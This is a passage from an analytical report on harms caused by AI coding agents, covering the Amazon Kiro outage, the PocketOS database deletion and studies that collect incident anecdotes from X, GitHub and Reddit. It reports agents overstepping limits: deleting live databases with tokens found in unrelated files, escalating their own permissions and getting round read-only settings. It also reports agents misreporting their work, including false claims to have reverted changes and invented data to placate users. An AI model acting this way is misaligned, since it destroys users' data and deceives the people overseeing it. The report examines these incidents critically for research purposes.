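Amazon replied in a public post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It stressed that the interruption had affected a single service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon also told reporters that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

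Amazon did not deny that the engineer was using Kiro, and the newspaper's sources did not deny that the permissions were too broad. The broad permissions made the deletion possible, but they do not explain why Kiro deleted a live system, which a careful engineer with the same permissions would probably not have done. If Amazon's comparison with other tools is right, the outage does not meet the AI Incident Database's requirement that the harm depend on the AI system.

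After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Peer review catches human mistakes as well as an agent's, so the new rule is consistent with both user error and agent error, although The Decoder suggests it fits poorly with the claim of user error.

In a post, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. Amazon was disputing only which part of the company was affected, but someone who read only the post could easily have concluded that there was no second event.

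The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in its news-based monitor, classifies the case as an incident despite Amazon's objection. Its AI-generated summary refers to "at least two outages" at AWS, which Amazon disputes. It also refers to "unauthorized changes" by Kiro, which does not match the newspaper's account that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes.

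### The edited briefing note

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious outages in a week. The longest lasted about six hours and left customers unable to check out. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for a 10 March engineering meeting on the site's problems. The note referred to a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (widespread effects) and "Gen-AI assisted changes". It also listed new uses of generative AI that still lacked established safeguards.

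Somebody removed the reference to AI-assisted changes from the document before the meeting. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw both versions, and Nolan reports that CNBC also described the deletion.

Amazon published another rebuttal on 11 March, according to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026). Amazon said that only one of the recent outages had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting a user error spread further than it should have. It also said the Financial Times had already corrected some of its first report.

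By Roytburg's account, the original note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon's reply counts outages in a single week, so even if only one of those involved AI, there could have been several more in the preceding months. The statement that the wiki case was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, since the engineer followed advice from an AI tool. The engineer could have checked the advice, but it still contributed to the failure.

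The accounts also differ on whether Amazon introduced a new rule. According to the Financial Times, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI. Both could be true if the requirement already existed, but neither account establishes whether it did.

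The edit to the note is well documented, but the reason for it is unknown. The editor may have wanted to protect the reputation of Amazon's AI products, or may equally have found that the first draft blamed AI for outages with other causes. Amazon's public reply did not address the edit. Some employees instead attributed the company's problems to job cuts, which they told the Financial Times had left their teams with more urgent incidents every day. Amazon disputed this.

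### Why employers have little reason to talk

An outage caused by AI would have been awkward for Amazon, which sells coding agents and planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The company had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025, and its chief executive had predicted that AI would let it manage with fewer people. Amazon may therefore have had a motive to play down AI's role, but that doesn't show that any particular statement was false.

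Most employers do not sell coding agents, but they too have little to gain from publicity. A company that reports a deletion must explain to customers why an agent could reach their data, while competitors benefit from the lesson. It can learn most of what it needs from an internal review. Amazon says it conducts such reviews after incidents whether or not they affected customers, and the Kiro outage led to new safeguards. Without the leak, other companies that give agents an engineer's full permissions would not have learned from Amazon's experience.

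Employees who know about a failure often cannot discuss it openly. One London engineer told Nolan that much of what cheaper staff had built with AI "broke often" and that senior engineers had to repair it. The engineer asked to remain anonymous because they were not authorised to talk to the press. An Amazon engineer, also anonymous, said that people were coming to rely on AI so much that they no longer reviewed the code. The number of employees who decide not to speak at all is undocumented.

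### The PocketOS deletion

A small company may have to disclose damage that its customers notice. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, is lifeof_jer, whose account of a database deleted in nine seconds appears earlier in this report.

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the deletion happened as follows:

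1. The agent found that a login credential did not match and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
2. It searched for an API token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.
3. The token also gave access to everything else in the company's Railway account. The agent used it to send a single deletion request, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.
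4. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so both disappeared.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday evening. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored it within an hour from separate disaster backups. The article also states that a three-month gap remained, but that appears to come from Crane's post, which was written before the recovery. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, states that the customer is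 "back up with all their data". Railway has an interest in saying so, but its account is more plausible because it is later and more direct. The lost Saturday was still a realized harm, and it fell mostly on rental companies that had never chosen to use a coding agent.

The four companies involved explained the event very differently:

| Company | Public explanation | What it had at stake |
|---|---|---|
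| PocketOS, the customer | Cursor's agent ignored its safety rules, and Railway's system let one request delete everything | It had customers in difficulty and had contacted lawyers |
| Cursor, the agent's vendor | No public statement when The Deep Dive reported | It advertises safeguards against destructive actions |
| Anthropic, the model's maker | No public statement when The Deep Dive reported | It sells the model, and a competing agent |
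| Railway, the hosting company | The token was valid but too broad, and an older route into its system lacked the usual delay before deletion | It wants developers to connect agents to its service |

Crane relied partly on the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken, and called this "the agent on the record". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that agents may write what will appease the user, so the confession is no better evidence than the Replit agent's. The deletion request is much stronger evidence, and Crane and Railway both published it.

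Crane and Abdelwahab disagreed about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks and that nothing had warned him how much this one could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. In a thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked whether the company would fix the problem. One commenter blamed Crane for leaving the token "in a random file".

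Crane's publicity seems to have worked. He contacted Railway's executives on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later they still could not tell him whether the data was recoverable. Cooper intervened after Crane's long post spread. This does not prove that the post caused the recovery, since Railway's staff may have been working on it all along. But within days Railway also made every deletion wait 48 hours, a delay its dashboard already had. That change protects all of Railway's customers and is the best argument for disclosure in this case.

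Railway's account admits faults but is also an advertisement. Abdelwahab recommends the company's own agent and a connection service through which, he writes, "it’s not possible for an agent to go rogue". Cursor and Anthropic stayed silent, perhaps because their lawyers advised it after Crane mentioned his own lawyers, or because they considered Railway's missing safeguard the main problem. Live Science asked Anthropic for comment but had not received a reply when it published its article.

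### What vendors have disclosed themselves

Vendors sometimes disclose their agents' failures themselves. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic's review, explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

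Anthropic blamed the models as well as the configuration, judging that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. That explanation is considerably more self-critical than "user error". Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

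These disclosures fit the earlier calculation about leaks, because other companies owned the affected systems and could have found traces of the intrusions. Breaking into a company may also hurt sales less than deleting the wrong folder, because it makes the model look powerful rather than careless. Both explanations are inferences about motive, and Anthropic may have disclosed the intrusions because it thought the public ought to know.

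Vendors have also published some figures on agents' errors. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it used a token from an unrelated file. But Anthropic designed the scenarios to provoke this behavior, so the percentages don't measure how many customers have experienced it.

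Ordinary users' losses are almost entirely missing from these disclosures. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions after users had made them public, but its acknowledgement does not show how many deletions occurred. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The Decoder's summary of that statement includes no figures, and outsiders cannot check Amazon's claim without its records.

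Vendors may not know how many harms their agents cause. A harness can record that an agent deleted a folder, but it may not record that the user wanted to keep the folder or restored it from a USB drive. Still, Anthropic has published how often users approve permission prompts, so it could presumably also publish how often they undo an agent's changes or complain right after a deletion. These figures would be imperfect, but they would cover users who never post anything.

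### Who profits from alarm

Some companies gain when a failure becomes widely known and frightening. Docker sells sandboxes for coding agents, and its "horror stories" include both the home-directory deletion and the Kiro outage. Docker quotes the engineer in the Kiro outage as supposedly typing "check the cost explorer issue in cn-northwest and propose a fix", but neither The Decoder's summary nor Amazon's statements contain this prompt. The wording matters because an agent asked only to propose a fix would have gone far beyond its instructions by deleting a live system. Without a source, the prompt should not count as evidence against Amazon.

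Docker also links the December outage to the two largest failures of Amazon's online store in March. It puts the losses at about 120,000 orders in one and an estimated 6.3 million in the other, and traces both to AI-written code. Amazon denies that such code played any part. The article then replays the Kiro case inside Docker's own product, where the deletion fails. Its general point about permissions is sound and agrees with the Financial Times's reporting, but Docker tells the case with more certainty and drama than the evidence supports.

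Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises "188 alarming cases" in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products, including one called Agent Guardian. The number may be accurate, but whether it is alarming depends on how often agents were used, since 188 failures in a billion uses would be reassuring.

Journalists often turn to such companies for comment. After Cursor's support bot invented a login policy, Fortune quoted the chief executive of Vectara, which sells tools to reduce such errors, calling it "exactly the worst-case scenario". Nolan relies on CodeRabbit, which sells code review, for several points. Its analysis of 470 proposed changes to open-source projects found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. The figure may be correct, but CodeRabbit would have had less reason to promote the opposite result.

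The press also has an interest in a good story. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote about PocketOS three days after Railway had recovered the data. The article mentions the recovery in one sentence and further down quotes Crane's earlier statement that three months of reservations "are gone". It also describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, although the AI Incident Database lists Anysphere as its maker. But the public would probably not know about Kiro's part in the AWS outage if journalists had not pursued it.

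Alarming coverage of some incidents does not make up for silence about others. A deleted production database can help sell sandboxes and newspapers, but a branch that a developer restored in five minutes is of little use to either business. The few famous cases may therefore look worse than they were, while thousands of minor ones remain unknown. Occasionally a vendor's commercial interest brings out an event that would otherwise have stayed private. David Loker, CodeRabbit's vice president of AI, told Nolan that an AI assistant had written code that looked valid but would have taken down the company's production database if released. Nobody released it, so most employers would have had no reason to mention the incident.

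## How researchers collect anecdotes from forums and issue trackers

Vendors and employers publish little about ordinary failures, so outside researchers rely mostly on what users post. Several groups have collected hundreds or thousands of anecdotes (informal public accounts by one person) from X, Reddit and GitHub. They usually follow the same six steps, each of which can introduce its own error.

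1. **Choose a source.** Researchers pick a place where people write about coding agents, such as a forum or a vendor's issue tracker. They miss everyone who posts elsewhere or tells no one.
2. **Search by keyword.** A search for "delete" finds "Claude deleted my thesis" but not "my thesis is gone, thanks Claude".
3. **Screen.** A cheap model usually throws out irrelevant posts. If it is too strict, real failures disappear, and if it is too lenient, the researchers get more posts than they can read.
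4. **Classify.** A person or a model decides whether each remaining post meets the study's criteria and what kind of failure it describes. Careful readers can disagree about this.
5. **Remove duplicates.** Ten posts about one deletion should count once. Missing a repeat makes the total too high, and merging two separate deletions makes it too low.
6. **Check by hand.** Someone reads what is left. This removes false alarms, but it cannot bring back a post lost at an earlier step, and a careful reader can still believe an invented story.

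Studies of issue trackers can skip the keyword search, because a tracker is small enough to download whole.

### Searching X for scheming

The study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience shows all six steps in unusual detail. They chose X because many people who use AI at work post there and because the Replit case first became public there. The posts they collected date from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

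To be collected, a post had to mention AI, contain a term suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. For misbehaviour alone, the researchers used more than 1,000 keywords, mostly variations on 175 basic terms. Some were specific ("privilege escalation") and others were very common words ("plan", "problem", "feedback"). The search returned 3,391,950 posts. It excluded text-only posts, even those in which a developer accurately described a deletion.

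The screening model kept 183,420 posts, or about one in 18. The researchers had told it to keep doubtful cases, but they describe the posts it kept using the wording of the highest of its four ratings. That suggests that posts rated "medium", which covered specific failures with limited evidence, were also discarded. The study reports no check of the 3.2 million discarded posts, so nobody knows how many real failures were among them.

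The scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave 895 of these posts at least 5 out of 9 for their evidence of scheming or related behaviour, the score they needed to count. After the removal of duplicates they became 698 unique incidents, in the study's sense of the word:

| Score | What the post showed | Unique incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Nothing relevant, or clearly an ordinary error | Not counted |
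| 2 | A claim without evidence | Not counted |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but incomplete or open to an ordinary explanation | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence that made an ordinary explanation less likely, but it was partial, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour that was limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
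| 8 | Very strong evidence of more severe or more clearly strategic behaviour | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, covert and strategic behaviour | 0 |

In the one incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him.

Nearly three quarters of the incidents have the lowest passing score. If the researchers had required a score of 6, they would have reported 182 incidents instead of 698.

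The score also doesn't measure damage. The researchers told the model to treat a doubtful case as an ordinary error, so an agent that wiped a folder because it misread a path should score 1. But an agent that secretly edited a settings file could score 5 or more, even if the user reversed the change within a minute. Some of the incidents also involve chatbots and are unrelated to programming. The 698 incidents therefore include many harms from coding agents but are not a count of them.

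The model also gave each post a harm score. One level was for consequences that needed only "routine corrective action", which is close to what this report calls absorbed harm. The study doesn't include a tally of these scores. It reports only that most of the harms were limited, minor or easy to recover from.

### How well the scoring worked

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts with the same rules. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured their agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that corrects for agreement by chance and counts large differences more than small ones. The experts reached 0.70, where 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then ran nine models on the same posts, three times each, and compared their scores with the experts' consensus, usually the average of the two ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the consensus, at 0.77.

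These results do not show that the model is a better judge than the experts, because an average of two ratings is steadier than a single rating and therefore easier to agree with. The researchers also used the same 52 posts to choose the best of nine models and to measure its agreement, so the figure is probably a little too high. More seriously, they had picked some posts that they thought showed scheming-related behaviour and some that they thought did not. Agreement on such a mixture does not measure how reliably the model separates a 4 from a 5, and that decision determined most of the total.

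### Merging posts about the same event

Removing duplicates was essential because 112 of the 895 posts were about one event, in which an agent called OpenClaw deleted a user's emails. Software first grouped posts whose summaries had similar wording, which produced 809 groups. It then reduced these to 690 by merging groups that shared a product and an action (such as "Claude" and deleting data), fell within 60 days of each other, and had at least slightly overlapping wording.

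The second step went wrong when the same product failed several people in similar ways. It merged posts about six unrelated deletions by Claude, including those of a mobile app's folder, a database and a user's Downloads folder. The posts ran from late December to early March. No rule allowed a direct match between posts that far apart, but each post was close enough to another for the software to link them in a chain. The posts were separated after a review of all groups of three or more revealed the mistake.

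The same review counted five posts about Replit as five incidents, which looks like the opposite error, overcounting. The study itself describes one post as a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another as a follow-up to a different Replit case, and a third as a round-up of several agents' failures. The details of the database deletion match the loss of Jason Lemkin's database, which happened before the study's period began.

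A few repeats hardly change a total of 698, but nobody reviewed the smaller groups, which may contain more. The study calls this step "manual review" but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it, so the model that scored the posts apparently also helped to check them.

### Guarding against fakes

Shaffer Shane and colleagues considered four ways in which a post could mislead them, and wrote instructions to the scoring model for each:

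- The screenshot may be doctored. The model had to judge whether the evidence was plausible and give 0 to promotions and scams as well as jokes.
- The screenshot may be real but the poster's account of it exaggerated. The model had to mark down posts with unclear context and choose the lower of two scores when uncertain.
- An ordinary error may look like scheming. The model had to assume an ordinary error if in doubt.
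- The behaviour may come from an experiment. The model had to flag such posts, and the researchers left them out.

All four safeguards depend on what a model can infer from the post alone. A link to a shared conversation is better evidence because the user can't edit the conversation on the vendor's site. But coding agents often run in a terminal, and their users may have only a screenshot to share.

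The researchers looked for outside evidence in some cases. For the matplotlib incident, they had the maintainer's account and the instructions that the agent's owner later published. They mention contacting the people who posted as a possible further safeguard, but do not report doing so.

### Two studies of GitHub issues

For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), Al Hasan and Biswas searched GitHub for "operational safety" failures, meaning unintended harm during normal use, when nobody is attacking the agent. They collected 16,586 issues from 13 repositories, including Claude Code's. Three language models voted on which issues to keep, leaving 789. The lead author and two annotators then read those and removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs with no effect on the user's systems, which reduced the set to 547.

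The researchers rated 326 of the 547 issues as high or critical in severity. In one critical case, an agent set up an oversized cloud database for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer noticed only six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400. In another, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code in an eight-hour session. These ratings depend on what the user wrote, so if a developer later recovered the code but never updated the issue, it would still count as a critical failure.

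The annotators first trained on 100 issues together. In two later tests, on 30 and 39 issues, their labels matched the lead author's almost perfectly (kappa of 0.93 and 1.00). These tests measured agreement on the kind of failure, but not on the earlier choice of which issues to keep. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that their filter may have excluded poorly documented failures.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues, in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), also used Claude Code's tracker, along with those of Codex and Gemini CLI, but they were looking for software bugs. The three trackers held 26,675 issues. The researchers read the 6,051 closed issues that carried a bug label and kept 3,864. Two authors decided independently which issues to keep, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.82.

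The problems in this second study were much milder. About 67% of the bugs were functions that did not work properly, and only 1.7% were security bugs. The most common symptoms were failed connections to the vendor's servers and problems with the terminal display. The researchers traced just 10% of the bugs to the model's behaviour, and in 38 cases the main symptom was a change that the user had not authorised.

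The two studies set out to collect different things, so they don't contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues left out reports they blamed on user misuse or wrong settings, which would exclude many deletions that a user had carelessly approved. They also don't count a model's one-off mistake as a bug. If an agent deletes the wrong folder once and nobody can reproduce it, the event belongs in the first study but may not qualify for the second. They considered only closed issues, which excluded any deletion report still open on 12 December 2025.

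Zhang and colleagues add that developers usually report failures that stop their work, but often tolerate or correct poor model output. This fits the evidence from session logs, where most problems caused users only some extra effort and loss of trust.

### Reddit posts that are not all events

*Impossible to hide secret* (Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) studies security and privacy in AI code editors, its term for tools such as Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code. The team downloaded 15.4 million posts and comments written on 46 Reddit forums between January 2023 and March 2026. A small model flagged 3,801 posts as possibly relevant. Two team members read all of them and disagreed on only 26 (a kappa of 0.967). After discussion, the team kept 446 posts.

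This study's screen was deliberately loose because people would read everything it let through. Unlike Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the researchers also read 300 of the posts their model had rejected, and found none relevant. That is good practice, but 300 posts are too few to show that the model missed little. Finding none in 300 is compatible with about 1% of rejected posts being relevant. The relevant forums had 1.1 million posts, and 1% of those would be 11,000 missed posts, about 25 times as many as the study kept.

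The study's inclusion rules allowed posts that "reported, questioned, or warned about" a problem, although the paper's introduction describes each of the 446 posts as a real issue that a developer had experienced. One post is a question about whether there is a roadmap for preventing the manipulation of Claude Code. Such general concerns make up 15.5% of the 297 security posts and 26.8% of the 194 privacy posts (some posts are in both groups). The study also counts posts and describes no step for merging those about the same event, so 446 is not a count of failures or of people affected.

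Akhond and colleagues tested one Reddit complaint themselves instead of only reading it. The user had said that Copilot opened a .env file despite settings that should have prevented it. The researchers built a similar project and asked Copilot to fix a database connection. After two rounds of follow-up requests, Copilot read the file and tried to change it. This is far better evidence than the original post because it doesn't depend on the accuracy of a stranger's account.

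Few studies recreate incidents involving AI agents to study them under controlled conditions, and the reconstructions are easy to get wrong. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) is one such study. When a Claude agent reviewed 26 of its reconstructions, it found 8 with a fault that undermined the test.

### A registry built from many sources

For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Every record needs a working link and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. The researchers set aside 52 further leads that had no such support.

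The registry separates real consequences from demonstrations. If a researcher shows that an agent could leak a company's emails but no customer is harmed, the record does not count as realized harm. A generative AI agent itself took the action in 336 records, and 81 of these (24%) involved realized harm.

That share depends heavily on which kinds of record the registry contains. Across all 487 records, 87 of the 92 accidents with no attacker caused harm, but only 5 of the 285 cases from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations did. If researchers published 50 more demonstrations, the share would fall from 24% to about 21% even if agents behaved the same way. One security researcher's website supplied so many of the 336 records that excluding it raises the share to 31%. Kumar and colleagues point all this out and warn against reading the figure as a risk.

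One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person checked all 487 records but could see those labels. Because the second check was not independent, the researchers rightly report no agreement figure. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. A supporting quotation shows that somebody made a claim, but not that the claim is true. For example, Kumar and colleagues write that the Replit deletion "caused real data loss", although Lemkin had restored the data.

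### What each collection counts

| Study | Source | Period | Collected | Kept | Unit counted | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | X | October 2025 to March 2026 | 3,391,950 posts | 698 | Incident, after merging posts | A model scored every screened post; people tested it on 52 and reviewed selected incidents |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 13 GitHub repositories | Monthly figures from June 2025 to January 2026 | 16,586 issues | 547 | Issue that describes a safety failure | The lead author and two annotators |
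| Akhond and colleagues | 46 Reddit forums | January 2023 to March 2026 | 15.4 million posts and comments | 446 | Post, including questions and warnings | Two authors read all 3,801 flagged posts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Issue trackers of three coding agents | Issues closed by 12 December 2025 | 26,675 issues | 3,864 | Closed bug report | Two authors, independently |
| Kumar and colleagues | 17 kinds of public source | 2022 to September 2026 | 602 candidates | 487 | Record of an event, a campaign or a security flaw | One curator, then a reviewer who could see the labels |

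The numbers in the "kept" column cannot be added up or ranked, since each study counts a different thing. Even a single issue report can contain several failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found more than one failure in 301 of 467 GitHub reports. By its method, a user whose agent ignored an instruction, deleted a file and then denied deleting it has had three failures but filed one issue. In the registry, an attack that hits a thousand companies is still one record.

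### Failures that turn up everywhere

Although the studies differ, they report the same few kinds of failure. The most obvious is that agents destroy something the user wanted to keep. Al Hasan and Biswas found destructive operations in 24.5% of the issues they studied, and 28.3% of the security posts that Akhond and colleagues kept were about deleted files or folders. Zhong and colleagues also found that agents mostly overwrote, deleted or leaked things.

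Agents also often break limits that users set. This was the most common failure in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection, appearing in 40.4% of issues. Getting around access controls, a separate category, appeared in 18.3% (an issue can have several labels). One developer told Claude to add new code to a live system without changing the existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. Such violations made up a smaller share of the security posts on Reddit, 16.5%. Broken instructions were also the most common problem in Tang and colleagues' session logs, so this complaint is not limited to people who post publicly.

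A third recurring problem is that agents give false reports about their own work. The agent told the developer with the broken configuration file that it had reverted its change, but it had not. Al Hasan and Biswas labeled 15.7% of their issues "deception", a term they use for any unsupported claim, without implying that the agent intended to mislead. A user on X twice asked Claude to confirm that it had saved some files. Claude said it had, but the contents existed only in the conversation and were lost when the harness shortened the conversation.

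Exposed secrets also appear in most of the collections, usually because an agent searched for a password to get past an error. Al Hasan and Biswas counted 44 such leaks. Some agents take the right action on the wrong target. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* lists 199 incidents, 67 involving coding agents, and in 25 of the 199 the agent acted on the wrong system, file, recipient or amount. Alexey Grigorev's course database is one of its examples.

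The collections agree partly because of how researchers assembled them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for the word "delete" and gave the scoring model the deletion of valuable data as an example of what to look for. Several studies also drew on Claude Code's issue tracker, and famous events appear in more than one collection. The Replit deletion, for example, is in the collections from X and Reddit, in the registry and in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*.

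## What collected anecdotes can and cannot show

A single well-documented post can prove that a coding agent is able to delete a home directory, but collecting more posts, even ten thousand, does not show how often agents do this or whether one vendor's agent does it more than another's. Anecdotes support claims about how a failure happens, what kinds of failure exist and whether failures are increasing less well than claims about what is possible, but better than claims about frequency. The same collection can therefore be good evidence for one claim and almost worthless for another.

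### Proving that a failure happens at all

One true case is enough to show that coding agents sometimes delete files their users wanted to keep. The case is true if the files were lost, the agent deleted them, and the user didn't stage the event. It doesn't matter whether the user is typical or how many other cases went unreported.

A large collection of anecdotes can show that a kind of harm occurs even if most of the posts are unreliable. Suppose 30 people independently report the same kind of deletion, and each report has only a 20% chance of being true. The chance that all 30 are false is 0.8^30, or about one in 800. This calculation fails if the reports share a source of error. Thirty people could repeat one invented story, or blame agents for files that a faulty cloud-storage program had removed.

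Shaffer Shane and colleagues use the posts they collected from X partly as "real-world proofs of existence" for behaviours that researchers had mostly seen in experiments. In one post, OpenAI's Codex acknowledged in its displayed reasoning that it was in read-only mode, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. In another, a Gemini agent edited the settings of an automated GitHub job so that it could change files it was only supposed to read. If either report is genuine, agents sometimes get around such limits outside the laboratory.

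It can be hard to tell whether a report is genuine. Even a link to a shared conversation, which the user can't edit, proves only that the model produced the text. An agent's statement that it deleted a database may be false, as was the Replit agent's claim that rollback was impossible. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as the deletion request in the PocketOS case, is much stronger.

A lone screenshot can establish little, as one of the stranger items from X shows. A second model writes the summary of Claude's reasoning that users see. In the screenshot, this model refuses to continue because the reasoning seems to contain hidden text. Shaffer Shane and colleagues raise the possibility that Claude was trying to deceive the summarising model, but add that they could not verify the screenshot. Even if it is real, the user may have planted the hidden text. The behaviour deserves an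 experiment, but it is too early to count it as something models are known to do.

### Bug reports written with AI

On issue trackers, invented reports are probably a smaller problem than reports that people write with AI and don't check. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. They counted a report as AI-involved if an AI system had found the bug or helped the user with the report, or if maintainers suspected AI had generated it. The share of such reports rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, because people can use AI without saying so.

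About 51% of the AI-involved reports contained enough information to rate as high quality, compared with 34% of the others, and part of the gap remained when the researchers compared reports from the same project and quarter. But when maintainers reached a verdict, they confirmed AI-involved reports about as often as the others. The confirmation rate for bugs that an AI system had found by itself was about 11 percentage points lower. Maintainers also rejected 23.53% of the AI-generated reproducers (steps or small programs meant to trigger the bug), compared with 5.14% of the others.

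Reports in which AI had helped to reproduce the bug had 2.25 times the odds of confirmation, while AI help with the writing made no detectable difference. These are associations, and people who reproduce a bug may also be more careful in other ways.

The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, suggests that the problem can change quickly. The project ended its bug bounty (payments for finding security flaws) in January 2026, after a flood of poor submissions had pushed the share confirmed as vulnerabilities below 5%. By April the share had recovered to about 16%, and in October the maintainer described the challenge as "high volume, high quality".

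Liu and colleagues studied ordinary software bugs, not damage by coding agents, but the trackers for coding agents presumably receive the same kind of report, and their users have an agent at hand to write it. A user whose files have vanished may well ask the agent that deleted them to file the issue. The agent can copy the exact command from the session, so its report could be more useful than one written from memory. It could also contain a wrong diagnosis that reads like the user's own observation. Researchers who collect issues therefore can't treat a tidy, complete report as more likely to be true, but they also shouldn't discard reports just because AI helped to write them.

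### Explaining how a failure happens

To explain a failure, researchers need a record of everything important the agent did beforehand, in the right order. They must also show that their explanation fits the record better than the alternatives, which usually requires repeating the events under controlled conditions. Few anecdotes meet these requirements. One exception is the report that Gemini CLI ignored its deny rules, because a contributor reproduced the fault.

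Many posts contain a confession from the agent. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list an agent called CofounderGPT that kept claiming to have fixed a fault, then invented data to make the fix look real. It said it did this "so you'd stop being angry". Another agent admitted to making up the results of a trading strategy "to sound authoritative".

These statements, which sound like motives, are answers to an accusation, as was the Replit agent's talk of panic. Models also tend to agree with people. In the survey for *Babysitting AI Agents*, 15 of the 17 participants who rated this tendency had seen an agent defer to them despite opposing evidence. If a user asks, "Did you fake this to calm me down?", the agent may say yes only because it tends to agree.

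An agent's confession can still be useful for its factual details, such as the command the agent quoted after wiping LovesWorkin's Mac. An investigator can check those details against the session log, but can't use the log to check the agent's stated motive.

Displayed reasoning is slightly better evidence than an explanation given later to an angry user, because the model produces it before or during the action. But it does not always reflect what drives the model's output, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise extra caution where it is the main evidence. They put more weight on incidents in which the agent visibly did something it should not have done.

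Even visible behaviour often fits more than one explanation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found many posts in which coding agents put code into live systems after their users had forbidden it. They suggest that models specialised in coding may have acquired an implicit goal of getting code written and released, which they then protect from restrictions. A more ordinary possibility is that the instruction was no longer in the agent's context, for example because the harness had shortened a long conversation. Researchers could test between the two by giving an agent the same task many times and, in some runs, repeating the prohibition just before the moment of release. If the repetition stopped nearly all the forbidden releases, forgetting would be the better explanation.

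The word "scheming" adds to the confusion. Bordoloi (2026), in *Research finds AI 'scheming' is increasing*, rejects it altogether, writing that "No AI is scheming, cheating or lying". Shaffer Shane and colleagues are more cautious than their title suggests. They concede that poor understanding of instructions could explain the database deletions in their collection at least as well as a hidden aim could. The claim that the deletions occurred stands under either explanation, but the choice of remedy depends on the cause. A stricter sandbox would help in both cases, while clearer instructions would help only if the agent had misunderstood.

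### Listing the kinds of failure

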